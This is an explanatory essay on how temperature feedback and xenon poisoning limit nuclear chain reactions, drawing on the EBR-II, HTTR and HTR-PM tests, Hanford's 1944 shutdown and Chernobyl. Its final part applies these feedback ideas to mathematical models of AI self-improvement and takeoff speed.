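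Whether the water does stay at the same temperature depends on how much heat the rest of the plant removes.

| What the cooling does | Rise in power | Rise in water temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Removes all the extra heat | 10 points | none |
| Removes 2 points more for each degree the water warms | 3.6 points | 1.8 °C |
| Removes the same amount as before | none | 2.8 °C |

Net reactivity returns to zero in every row, but something in the core must stay hotter to cancel the 100 pcm for as long as the rod stays out. In the last row, power returns to 50 percent because the plant removes only that much heat, but the water stays 2.8 degrees warmer. A second pull of the same size would have the same effect again. The feedback therefore sets no fixed ceiling on power, and operators routinely overcome it by pulling rods out or diluting the boron to raise output.

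Engineers have measured this settling at Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR), which has a graphite core, helium cooling and a full power of 30 megawatts. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which operators turned off the automatic power control, locked 15 of the 16 pairs of control rods and pulled the central pair out by 20, 30 or 40 millimetres. Each time, the power rose at once from 24 megawatts to a peak, then fell and settled above its starting level.

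The settled power depended only on how far the rods had moved. The peak power also depended on how fast they moved. It was higher at 5 millimetres per second than at 1, because the heavy graphite core warms slowly and the feedback lagged behind the power. At the end of each test the core was hotter than before, so it passed more heat to the helium, and the power had to be higher to balance this. The second row of the table is an example.

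### Why power follows the turbine

A pressurised-water reactor connected to a turbine is closer to the last row. If its operators pull out control rods without changing the turbine's load, the power rises for a while, but the steam generators do not remove the extra heat, so the water warms. This lowers reactivity, and the power falls back to the level set by the turbine's load.

The same mechanism lets the turbine control the reactor. The NRC manual gives the example of a cut in turbine load from 60 to 50 percent with no movement of the rods. The reactor then produces more heat than the turbine takes, so the water warms. Each degree Fahrenheit of warming removes 20 pcm of reactivity, and a fall of two percentage points in power restores it by cooling the fuel. When the water is 5 °F (2.8 °C) hotter, the power is 50 percent, and the 100 pcm lost through warmer water is balanced by the 100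 pcm gained through cooler fuel.

When the load increases, the turbine's valves open, steam pressure drops, and cooler water returns to the core, which adds reactivity until the reactor's power matches the new load. Operators still move the rods during such changes, but they do it to keep the water at its planned temperature.

This works only if the moderator coefficient is negative and the reactor is above the point of adding heat. It is also approximate, because hotter water changes the steam pressure and therefore the load on some turbines. Still, demand mostly determines the steady power in a plant of this kind, and the coefficients determine how far temperatures move as the reactor settles at that power.

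### Turning off the cooling

If cooling sets the steady power, a reactor that loses its cooling should fall to a very low power by itself. Argonne National Laboratory tested this on 3 April 1986 at its Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests that started at full power, both without a scram (the emergency insertion of control rods).

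EBR-II produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 of electricity. Its metal fuel, a uranium alloy, sat in a large pool of liquid sodium. It was a fast reactor, running on neutrons that had not been slowed down, so it had no moderator coefficient. Its main feedback was thermal expansion. As the sodium, the fuel and the core's support structure heated up, they expanded, and more neutrons escaped without causing a fission.

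In the first test, the loss of flow, the team bypassed the automatic trips that would normally have shut the reactor down and then turned off the pumps. As the sodium slowed, it became hotter inside the core, reactivity fell, and the power dropped with the flow. Natural circulation then carried away the remaining heat. Because the feedback depended mostly on the ratio of power to flow, the temperature at the top of the core tended to return towards its normal value after the initial rise.

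The size of that initial rise depended on how long the pumps took to stop. When they took 300 seconds, the highest predicted cladding temperature, including the margin for error, was 672 °C. When they took about 95 seconds, which simulated a power cut, it was 802 °C, above the usual limit of 715 °C for such events. Before running the faster version, the team had to justify a higher limit by doing furnace tests and running a trial fuel assembly hot until it failed. The feedback was strong enough in both versions, but the slower stop gave it more time to take effect.

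In the second test, the loss of heat sink, the team kept the main pumps running and stopped the sodium loop that carried heat from the pool to the steam plant. This warmed the pool and the sodium entering the core. The core loses 0.30 dollars of reactivity as it goes from zero to full power and regains it as power falls back to zero, so the warmer sodium had to remove 0.30 dollars to shut the reactor down. At 0.004 dollars per degree Fahrenheit, that takes a rise of 75 °F (42 °C), which is about what the team measured. (The paper's Celsius version of the coefficient, 0.0022 dollars, looks like a conversion error, since it would require a rise of 136 °C.) The temperature at the top of the core never rose above its starting value.

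A small Doppler effect helped here. Metal conducts heat well, so the fuel ran only a little hotter than the sodium and added little reactivity as it cooled. Uranium oxide fuel runs much hotter, so the Doppler effect adds a lot of reactivity when power falls, and the coolant must get even hotter to cancel it. Planchon and colleagues therefore expected reactors with oxide fuel to respond much less favourably. Doppler feedback ends bursts well but makes it harder for a reactor to shut itself down when it loses its cooling.

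The tests covered only a loss of cooling. According to the team's analysis, a control rod moving out of the core during the loss-of-flow test could easily have overpowered the feedbacks and overheated the fuel. The team prevented this by cutting power to the motors that withdraw the rods, and left an emergency shutdown armed in case the core became too hot.

### The Chinese and Japanese tests

In 2023, Tsinghua University ran loss-of-cooling tests on the HTR-PM, a commercial plant at Shidao Bay in China's Shandong province. The plant has two reactors of 200 megawatts each. Helium cools a bed of graphite balls, each six centimetres across and holding thousands of coated fuel particles. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives the core's power density as 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, about a thirtieth of a pressurised-water reactor's, and the proven fuel temperature limit as 1,620 °C.

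Fission products keep releasing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6 or 7 percent of the original power, and no change in reactivity can stop this decay heat. The HTR-PM's designers kept the reactors small and their power density low so that the heat could escape through the vessel wall by conduction, radiation and natural circulation.

The university tested one reactor in August and the other on 1 September, with each starting at 200 megawatts. (*China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* gives the August date as the 13th, while Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, gives it as the 23rd.) Cutting the power supply stopped the helium blowers and the feedwater pumps. NEI Magazine reports that the nuclear reactions slowed on their own and the reactors stabilised in about 35 hours.

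However, the German reactor safety organisation GRS points out in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* that the loss of power also triggered a scram, which inserted the shutdown rods, so the rods and the feedback lowered the reactor's power together. The tests are good evidence that a commercial-scale reactor can remove its decay heat without pumps, but they provide little evidence about whether feedback alone would have ended the chain reaction.

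The HTTR in Japan provides better evidence on that point, though on a smaller scale. In 2024, with the reactor at its full power of 30 megawatts, its operators stopped all three helium circulators and kept the control rods from going in. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that power fell almost to zero within 15 minutes as the core warmed.

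About 14 hours later the chain reaction started again, because the core had cooled, which gave back reactivity, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had partly decayed. With the rods out and the pumps off, the power rose briefly and then settled at about 1.2 percent, or 360 kilowatts, while the fuel was at about 800 °C. Nagasumi and colleagues found that water-cooled panels around the vessel were removing enough heat to hold the reactor at that power.

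### Positive coefficients

When a coefficient is positive, heating adds reactivity. Suppose the water in the earlier example holds so much boron that each degree of warming adds 5 pcm instead of removing 36. If the operator again adds 100 pcm and the cooling again removes two more points of power for each degree, the power settles 13 points higher instead of 3.6, with the water 6.7 degrees warmer.

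If the cooling removes only as much heat as before, the power never settles. The fuel's feedback alone holds power ten points above the rate of heat removal, so the water keeps warming, and each degree adds another half a point of power. According to the NRC manual, power would not escalate this way, because the fuel coefficient is always negative and stronger than the water's. In this simple model that is not quite enough, because heat removal must also rise by more than half a point for each degree the water warms. In practice it does rise, since hotter water passes more heat to the steam generators.

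If the overall power coefficient is positive, no power level is stable without outside control. A small rise in power adds reactivity, which raises power further, and a small fall likewise leads to a larger one. Reactors that use graphite to slow neutrons and water for cooling, such as the one at Chernobyl, can behave this way at low power, because the water mostly absorbs neutrons and boiling it away raises k.

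### Cold water

A negative coefficient carries the opposite risk, since anything that suddenly cools the core adds reactivity. If a steam pipe breaks, the escaping steam draws heat from the reactor's water just as a larger turbine load would, and the reactor's power rises to match the leak. In the HTR-PM, a leaking steam generator could also add reactivity by letting water into the core, because the steam side is at a higher pressure than the helium. GRS notes that the designers put the steam generator lower than the reactor and made it possible to isolate the generator.

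The risk continues after an emergency shutdown. As the fuel in the NRC's example cools from full power, it adds up to 1,025 pcm of reactivity. If the water then cooled by 50 degrees at a constant 36 pcm per degree, it would add another 1,800 pcm. The control rods have to offset both, a total of more than four dollars of reactivity. Adding boron would be too slow, so operators have to keep the rods above a minimum height from which dropping them removes enough reactivity. The minimum height rises with power, because a reactor at higher power regains more reactivity as it cools.

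## Fission-product poisoning: a limit that acts hours late

Heating slows a chain reaction within seconds or minutes. Fission also lowers reactivity more slowly by producing some fragments that absorb neutrons, which engineers call poisons. The strongest, xenon-135, builds up over many hours, and its effect on a running reactor has an upper limit. It unexpectedly shut down the first large reactor in 1944 and contributed to the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

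### Where xenon comes from

About 6 percent of fissions produce tellurium-135, which turns into iodine-135 within a minute or so. Iodine absorbs few neutrons, but it decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of 6.57 hours, according to the US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*. Another 0.3 percent of fissions produce xenon directly.

Xenon-135 disappears by decaying, with a half-life of 9.10 hours, and by absorbing neutrons, which turns it into xenon-136, a weak absorber. The cross section of xenon-135, a measure of how large a target the nucleus presents to a neutron, is 2.6 million barns, compared with 41,000 barns for samarium-149, the second most important poison.

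Two balance equations follow, with time in hours:

change in iodine = iodine from fission − iodine that decays

dI/dt = 0.06F − 0.1055I

change in xenon = xenon from fission + iodine that decays − xenon that decays − xenon that absorbs neutrons

dX/dt = 0.003F + 0.1055I − 0.0762X − bX

Here I and X are the numbers of iodine and xenon atoms, and F is the number of fissions per hour. The decay rates, 0.1055 and 0.0762, are 0.693 divided by the half-lives. The rate at which a xenon atom absorbs neutrons, b, is 0.0094 per hour for every 10^12 of neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second.

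### A limit with a maximum strength

If a reactor runs at constant power for two days or so, iodine and xenon stop changing. Setting both equations to zero gives

X = 0.063F ÷ (0.0762 + b)

Since xenon absorbs bX neutrons an hour, the number lost for each fission is

0.063 × b ÷ (0.0762 + b)

At low flux, b is small and most xenon decays before it can absorb a neutron, so the loss grows in proportion to the flux. At high flux, nearly every xenon atom absorbs a neutron, and the loss levels off at 0.063 neutrons per fission, because each fission makes an average of only 0.063 xenon atoms and each atom removes one neutron. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, so the largest possible loss is about 2.5 percent of them, which is a reactivity loss of 2,520 pcm, or nearly four dollars.

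DOE's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a later training text, says xenon approaches this limit at a flux of about 10^15. The equations give the following values at lower fluxes. The last two columns show what happens if the reactor then shuts down.

| Neutron flux | Reactivity lost while running | Highest loss after shutdown | Time of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 280 pcm | 280 pcm | almost no peak |
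| 10^13 | 1,400 pcm | 1,700 pcm | 5 hours |
| 5 × 10^13 | 2,200 pcm | 5,600 pcm | 9 hours |
| 10^14 | 2,300 pcm | 10,200 pcm | 10 hours |

If xenon were the only thing limiting its power, a reactor with an excess reactivity of 1,260 pcm would settle at a flux of 8.1 × 10^12. That excess is half the most that xenon can offset, and at that flux xenon is as likely to absorb a neutron as to decay. With an excess of 2,000 pcm, the reactor would settle at about four times that flux, and with 2,400 pcm at twenty times. Each equal increase in reactivity therefore raises the power by more than the last. At 2,520 pcm or more, no flux would be high enough for xenon to stop the rise, and something else would have to.

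### The peak after shutdown

When a reactor shuts down, the neutrons that were destroying xenon disappear, but the iodine already in the fuel keeps turning into xenon. At a flux of 5 × 10^13 neutrons per square centimeter per second, the core holds about five times as much iodine as xenon, so the xenon more than doubles before its own decay brings it down.

The amount of iodine rises in proportion to power, because only decay removes it. Doubling the flux from 5 × 10^13 to 10^14 hardly changes how much xenon reduces the running reactor's reactivity, but it nearly doubles the xenon peak after shutdown. An operator who judged the poison only by its effect at steady power would miss most of what was accumulating.

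If the control rods cannot add enough reactivity to make up for the peak, the reactor cannot restart, and operators must wait out the xenon dead time. In the third row of the table, if pulling out the remaining rods would add 2,000 pcm, the operators would have a little under three hours to restart, ignoring temperature effects. After that they would have to wait until about twenty hours after the shutdown. DOE says that reactors usually have less than 10,000 pcm in reserve, and power reactors therefore normally keep their flux to about 5 × 10^13 so that they can restart in time. About three days after a shutdown, nearly all the xenon is gone.

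### How a delay produces swings

A rise in power first destroys xenon faster, while the supply from iodine stays at its old level for hours. Reactivity goes up, which tends to raise power further. If iodine turned into xenon instantly, more power would mean more xenon at once, and the feedback would be negative.

If the flux doubles from 2.5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^13 and stays there, the equations show xenon's effect falling from 1,900 pcm to about 1,400 in the first few hours, then climbing to about 2,200. It returns to 1,900 after about fifteen hours. Until then, xenon's effect is weaker than before the flux rose, so the operators must insert rods or rely on heating to hold the power steady.

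In a large core, this delay can make power swing back and forth between regions. Suppose a rod movement makes the top half slightly more powerful than the bottom. The extra neutrons destroy xenon in the top half, so its power rises further. Xenon collects in the bottom half and reduces the power there. The top half is also making more iodine, which becomes xenon hours later. The top half's power then falls while power rises in the bottom half, which has made little iodine, and the cycle repeats in reverse.

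DOE says these xenon oscillations have a period of about fifteen hours and can change local power by a factor of three or more with little change in total power. An operator watching only the total could miss them. They occur where neutrons from one region have little effect on distant regions. Strongly negative temperature coefficients damp them, because the hotter region loses reactivity long before its xenon builds up.

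### Samarium and fuel burnup

Samarium-149 forms from promethium-149, which has a half-life of 53.1 hours. Unlike xenon, samarium is stable, so only neutrons remove it from a running reactor. Doubling the flux doubles both its production and its removal, so the steady amount is the same at any power. Samarium takes about 500 hours to reach this amount in DOE's typical case, and longer at low flux, because the build-up depends on the total number of neutrons that have passed through the fuel.

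Samarium's effect is also smaller. Since 1.4 percent of fissions lead to samarium, the same calculation used for xenon gives a loss of about 560 pcm. An IAEA training page puts the maximum at 1,000 pcm. After a shutdown, the remaining promethium decays into more samarium, which stays until the reactor runs again and destroys it.

Many other fission products absorb neutrons weakly. DOE treats them as a single group that grows with every fission. The uranium-235 also runs down. Both effects depend on the total energy the fuel has produced, known as its burnup, so running at half power only doubles the time they take. Neither effect levels off, so a core eventually can't sustain a chain reaction at any power.

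Designers postpone that point by loading more fuel than the reactor needs at first. They offset the surplus with boric acid and with solid "burnable poisons" of boron or gadolinium, which weaken as they absorb neutrons. Operators eventually have to refuel. Fast reactors such as EBR-II also use up their fuel, but they avoid most of the poisoning because xenon and samarium absorb strongly only when neutrons are slow.

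### Hanford, September 1944

The chemical company DuPont built and operated the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, gives its design power as 250 megawatts, nearly a hundred times that of the previous record-holder. It started up on 26 September 1944, with Fermi present, and stopped the next day. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* quotes the physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalling the shutdown: "The reactor went dead, just plain dead! Everybody stood around and stared."

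The reactor had shut down without any control rod going in. It recovered by itself after some hours, then shut down again when the operators raised its power. Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont manager, plotted the readings during the night. In Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, he recalls that they fell on a straight line and that he recognized this as radioactive decay. (He remembers using log-log paper, but radioactive decay makes a straight line on paper with only one logarithmic scale.) The physicist John Wheeler then proposed that iodine was decaying into a xenon isotope that absorbs neutrons, and Fermi's calculations confirmed it.

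The balance equations explain the episode. A fresh core contains no xenon, so it can reach a power it cannot sustain. Over the following hours, iodine builds up and decays into xenon, which uses up the spare reactivity and shuts the reaction down. As the xenon decays, the reactivity returns and the cycle can start again.

Earlier reactors had not revealed the problem because they ran at much lower power, where xenon's effect is small (*Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, a letter to Physics Today). According to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation in charge of the bomb project, a much stronger absorber would probably have shown up in the test reactors in time for the designers to allow for it.

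At the first start-up the reactor had uranium in only 901 of its 2,004 fuel tubes. The physicists found that it could run continuously at about 3 megawatts in that state and predicted 216 megawatts with every tube filled, about seventy times the power from just over twice as many tubes. Power can rise this steeply with the reserve of reactivity because the poisoning saturates. The physicists expected the power to rise further as neutrons destroyed boron and other impurities and as some of the new plutonium began to fission.

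The reactor had extra tubes because the engineers had left a margin beyond the 1,500 that theory had indicated would be enough. In an account published by the Nuclear Museum, Dale Babcock of DuPont recalls warning with his colleague George Graves that the smaller design would probably not reach 250 megawatts. They proposed 2,004 tubes when the shield blocks were about to be shipped. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, notes that some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious. Wheeler had warned that fission products might absorb neutrons, but nobody knew how strongly xenon did so. The margin was meant to cover unknown poisons, and it happened to be large enough.

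The operators discharged the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944, and the reactor reached its full design power in February 1945. The two sister reactors, D and F, started with full loads.

The reserve made the reactors more dangerous after a long shutdown, when the xenon was gone but the extra fuel remained. The control rods then had to hold back all the reactivity that xenon offsets at power. The Manhattan District's history describes the reactors as much more hazardous at such times than anyone had expected. They were safe to start only because the designers had also provided nine control rods where theory called for about three.

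### Chernobyl, April 1986

At Chernobyl, operators again used reserve reactivity to overcome xenon, this time by withdrawing control rods. *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, INSAG-7, 1992) revises a 1986 account that had blamed the operators almost entirely. It includes a Soviet commission's report with a timeline of the accident.

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a large Soviet design that used graphite to slow the neutrons and boiling water to cool the fuel. The staff planned to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it ran down. They began lowering the power early on 25 April and held it at about half. That afternoon the Kiev grid controller asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor stayed at about half power until 23:10.

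The commission's timeline lists the reactivity margin, which is how much reactivity the operators could still add by pulling out every rod. The margin is measured in standard control rods, and the required minimum was 15.

| Time | State of the reactor | Reactivity margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | power reduction begins | 31 rods |
| 07:10 | about half power | 13.2 rods |
| 15:20 | about half power | 16.8 rods |
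| 23:10 | power reduction resumes | 26 rods |
| 26 April, 01:22:30 | 200 megawatts | 8 rods |

The fall and recovery on 25 April match DOE's description of a reactor reduced to half power. Xenon rises for seven or eight hours, because iodine from the earlier high power keeps decaying into it, and then slowly falls. After 23:10 the power went much lower. At 00:28, during a switch between control systems, it dropped to 30 megawatts for reasons the commission could not establish. The operators got it back only to 200 megawatts, far below the 700 planned for the test, but went ahead.

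To hold even that power against the growing xenon, the operators pulled out nearly all the rods. They probably did not know how small the margin had become. The computer that calculated it was some 50 metres from the control desk and had become unreliable, and the figure of 8 rods was calculated after the accident. They also thought the margin was for keeping the power evenly spread. According to the IAEA, they did not know that it affected the void coefficient.

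In an RBMK, boiling adds reactivity, and it adds more when the control rods are out because the water then does a larger share of the absorbing. Fuel burnup had already strengthened this effect. A fresh RBMK core contained extra fixed absorbers, which the operators removed as the fuel aged, and this moved the void coefficient from negative to strongly positive. In a core with well-used fuel, losing all the cooling water would add four to five dollars of reactivity. By the night of the test, the void coefficient outweighed every other feedback, so any rise in power would cause a further rise.

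Two other conditions made a surge more likely. Because eight pumps were running, the water entered the core close to boiling and held little steam, so a little extra heat would produce a lot of steam. Xenon had collected in the middle of the core, leaving the top and bottom halves to run almost as separate reactors.

At 01:23:04 the operators closed the turbine's steam valves. The four pumps it powered slowed down, and more of the water boiled. At 01:23:40 someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, which should have ended the reaction. But each rod had a graphite section hanging beneath it, with water below the graphite. When a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core and added reactivity there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Within three seconds of the button press, the power had passed 530 megawatts, and six seconds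 later a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst.

The IAEA says that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. It thinks the extra steam likely contributed and the shutdown rods were probably the decisive factor. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found the fault in the rods, but nobody corrected it. The IAEA still criticizes the operators for changing the test on the spot and for leaving the rods where they could not stop the reaction quickly.

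Xenon had held the power down for hours, as a limiting effect should. But to overcome it, the operators withdrew rods that were also needed to keep the void coefficient in check and to be available in an emergency. Xenon could not limit the surge, because iodine formed during those seconds would have taken hours to decay into xenon.

Within weeks of the accident, Soviet engineers announced changes to the remaining RBMK reactors. They added fixed absorbers, raised the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30, and kept the long control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

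## How feedback of this kind changes a model of AI self-improvement

### What corresponds to what

In a model that applies reactor feedback to AI, the speed of progress is a better match for a reactor's power than the level of capability is. Better AI does help to make still better AI, much as neutrons make more neutrons. But when k is 1, a reactor's power stays constant, whereas when r is 1, software quality, A, keeps growing and only its proportional growth rate stays constant.

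Let g be that speed, the proportional growth rate of A. With research fully automated and chips fixed, g is proportional to A^φ, where φ = λ − β, and φ is positive when r is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "fizzling out" for the case in which φ is negative and progress slows. In what follows, φ is the loop's advantage, meaning the gain from a bigger AI workforce minus the loss from the work getting harder.

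| Reactor | AI systems that improve AI |
|---|---|
| Power | Speed of progress, g |
| Energy released so far | Number of times A has doubled |
| Reactivity above critical | The advantage, φ |
| Power is steady at k = 1 | Speed is steady at r = 1 |
| Reactivity lost per unit of energy | Advantage lost per doubling of A |
| Time from one fission to the next | Time from one AI system to its improved successor |
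| Outside source of neutrons | Growth in the stock of chips |

The second row follows from the first because energy is power added up over time, and the number of doublings of A is the speed of progress added up over time.

On this reading, speed levels off first. An AI loop at constant speed keeps doubling A, just as a reactor at constant power keeps releasing energy. If A doubled every 4.5 months without speeding up, it would still grow more than sixfold a year and a million-fold in seven and a half years. Someone who says that an AI takeoff will "level off like a reactor" may mean that its speed stops rising, or may be making the much stronger claim that capability stops rising.

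The analogy is imperfect. A reactor's power grows by the same factor every second at a fixed k, while at a fixed φ, g grows by the same factor with every doubling of A, and the doublings get shorter as g rises. It is as if a reactor's generation time shrank whenever its power went up. The growth equation therefore reaches infinity on a definite date when φ is positive, while a reactor at constant k only grows exponentially.

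### Constant diminishing returns are not a feedback

Diminishing returns in AI self-improvement and Doppler broadening both hold back a self-reinforcing process. In the standard equation, β is a constant, so it reduces the advantage by the same amount at the fiftieth doubling as at the first, whereas Doppler broadening reduces reactivity more as the burst releases energy and heats the fuel. A constant β is more like neutron leakage from a cold core, which helps determine whether k starts above or below 1 and then stays the same.

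If β is large enough to put r below 1, progress slows but never stops. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the rule that each additional percent of cumulative research changes the speed of progress by r − 1 percent. In the earlier example, where r is 0.8, every doubling of cumulative research lowers the speed by about 13 percent. A then grows roughly as the 6.7th power of elapsed time. If A finished doubling in year 10, it would double again by around year 11, and if it finished doubling in year 100, it would double again by around year 111.

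If r starts above 1, a constant β does not stop the acceleration. In a footnote to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord remarks that the standard models treat diminishing returns as "scale-free", meaning the returns follow the same pattern at every level of A, so diminishing returns alone cannot halt its rise. He attributes this to the simple form of the equation and adds that more flexible equations level off easily. (His r is 1 + φ, so his r of 1.39 would be a φ of 0.39.) Diminishing returns can bound an accelerating loop only if they get worse as A rises.

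### A loop below the threshold still multiplies

When r is below 1, the loop cannot sustain acceleration by itself, but it can still amplify growth from other sources, such as the ongoing growth in the stock of chips.

Suppose the chips available for research grow at a fixed proportional rate, m. Research effort is the number of chips times A, so it grows at m + g. For the speed of progress to be constant, the push from growing effort, λ(m + g), has to equal the drag from harder problems, βg. Dividing by β gives

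g = r(m + g)

which rearranges to

g = rm ÷ (1 − r)

Without the loop, research effort would grow at m and software at rm, a relation that Cunningham and colleagues use to estimate returns to research from historical growth rates. The loop multiplies both growth rates by 1/(1 − r). This is because 1 percent more chips raises effort by 1 percent, which improves software by r percent, which raises effort by another r percent, and so on, for a total increase in effort of 1 + r + r² + … percent. Fermi's pile multiplied stray neutrons by 1/(1 − k) in the same way before it became critical.

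If chips double once a year and r is 0.5, software also doubles once a year, compared with half a doubling without the loop. At an r of 0.8 it doubles four times a year, and at 0.9 nine times. A small error in r near the threshold greatly changes the predicted speed, just as the last few bricks greatly changed the readings in Chicago.

The loop takes time to reach these speeds. In the equation, g follows an S-curve: it rises exponentially at the rate λm and then flattens as it nears its steady value. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.75 and chips doubling yearly, going from one software doubling a year to three would take a little over five years. If the chip supply stopped growing once the loop had reached its steady four doublings a year, the speed would halve in about two and a half years. The model does limit the speed, which only growth in the chip supply sustains, but A has no ceiling in this model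 either.

The calculation counts chips only as places to run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips that experiments need.

### An advantage that shrinks as AI improves

A counterpart to Doppler broadening needs an advantage that falls as A rises. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for each doubling:

d ln g / d ln A = φ − s ln A

Here φ is the advantage at the start, when A is 1, and s is how quickly the advantage wears away. Integrating gives

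ln(g/g₀) = φ ln A − s(ln A)²/2

where g₀ is the starting speed. This is the parabola of the burst model, with ln A in place of the energy E, φ in place of the excess reactivity x, and s in place of the feedback strength c. The logarithm of the speed takes the place of power itself. Speed peaks when ln A reaches φ/s and is back at its starting value at 2φ/s, so as many doublings come after the peak as before it.

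Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes academics and researchers at AI companies, give reasonable starting numbers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They average estimates for three areas of AI research to get a φ of 0.39 and assume that A takes 4.5 months to double at first. If φ never changed, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. All the remaining doublings, infinitely many, would fit into the next two months. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below 1 because computing has physical limits, and that nobody knows how far off those limits are.

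Now let the advantage disappear after ten doublings, an assumption chosen only for illustration. It loses a tenth of its starting value, 0.039, each time A doubles. After n doublings the speed, compared with the start, is

2^(0.39 × (n − n²/20))

The speed peaks at n = 10, at 2^1.95, or about 3.9, times its starting value. If the starting pace is one doubling per 4.5 months, adding up the doubling times puts this peak at about 20 months. By month 40, A has doubled 20 times, to about a million times its starting value, and the speed is back where it began. At constant speed, the same growth would have taken 90 months.

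| Doublings until the advantage is gone | Peak speed, compared with the start | Month of the peak | Month when speed is back at its start | Growth in A by then | Months needed at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 times | 15 | 29 | a thousand-fold | 45 |
| 10 | 3.9 times | 20 | 40 | a million-fold | 90 |
| 20 | 15 times | 21 | 42 | a trillion-fold | 180 |

An advantage that lasts 20 doublings instead of ten moves the peak by only about a month, because the extra doublings happen when progress is fastest. The date at which such a takeoff slows down is therefore very weak evidence of how far it went.

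Unlike a TRIGA pulse, the loop does not shut itself off, but its speed falls below the starting level and keeps falling. If the advantage lasts ten doublings, the first 25 doublings would take eight years, and the speed would then be 18 percent of its starting value. After 30 doublings it would be under 2 percent of the starting value, and the next doubling would take more than twenty years. A process that doubled A every 4.5 months without ever accelerating would catch up after a little over nine and a half years. A would still have no strict ceiling, but capability would have levelled off for most practical purposes.

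Cunningham and colleagues show how the advantage could shrink in this way when AI helps with only part of the work, and they call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the computing, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing to 55 percent of what it was, so overall efficiency rises 1.8 times. Making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. A further 1 percent gain in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent at the start, but by only 0.09 percent after the tenfold improvement. Their other example is a method that is already close to its natural limit, such as code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity and can at best double its efficiency.

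Cunningham and colleagues stress that meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration today does not guarantee meeting it later. Tadepalli's definition of a software intelligence explosion requires the speed to keep rising as A goes to infinity. None of the cases in the table would qualify, including the trillion-fold one. The definition is sensible for a theorem, but falling outside it would do little to reassure people living through those 42 months.

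### How abruptly the limit arrives

Ord uses a different kind of limit. He takes the ordinary equation for growth, writes its right-hand side as f(A), and subtracts a damping term that starts out tiny:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

When f(A) is small compared with K, the damping has little effect and growth looks exponential or faster. As f(A) approaches K, growth stops, so A follows an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling. Ord suggests that the damping could come from running out of room for improvement or from the strain of a system's growing size and complexity, in which case growth could stop well short of any optimal design.

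Progress slows with much less warning under this limit. With f(A) equal to A^1.39, which gives the same starting advantage as before, the speed of progress peaks when A is about a third of its ceiling, less than two doublings from the end. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, progress would peak in month 17 at more than a hundred times its initial speed and then stop almost at once. When the advantage wore away gradually over ten doublings, A also grew a million-fold before the speed fell back to its initial value, but the speed peaked at only 3.9 times that value. The steepness of the feedback mattered in the burst model too.

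Some economic models have built-in ceilings. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, software and hardware growth slows as each approaches a limit that users can set. The results of such a model depend heavily on how high the limits are and how growth slows near them.

### A floor on generation time

At a peak speed of a hundred times the starting rate, A would double in little more than a day. Ord doubts that improvement could go that fast, because each round of the loop takes time.

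A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately contributes to the next. Real AI development goes in steps, because a system can't help build its successor until it is finished. Ord therefore tracks how much A rises in each round and how long the round takes, which he calls the generation time by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity by that date, however steeply the gains increase.

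A can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Halving the time each round does this, since 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters. Ord shows that A can reach infinity in finite time even if each round adds less than the one before, provided the total of the gains has no bound.

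The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers ran on the chips they were improving, and the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would be complete in four years. Ord thinks doubling times are very unlikely to keep shrinking this way in reality. Among the loops he lists, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining (the main stage of building a language model) takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model takes seconds. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same.

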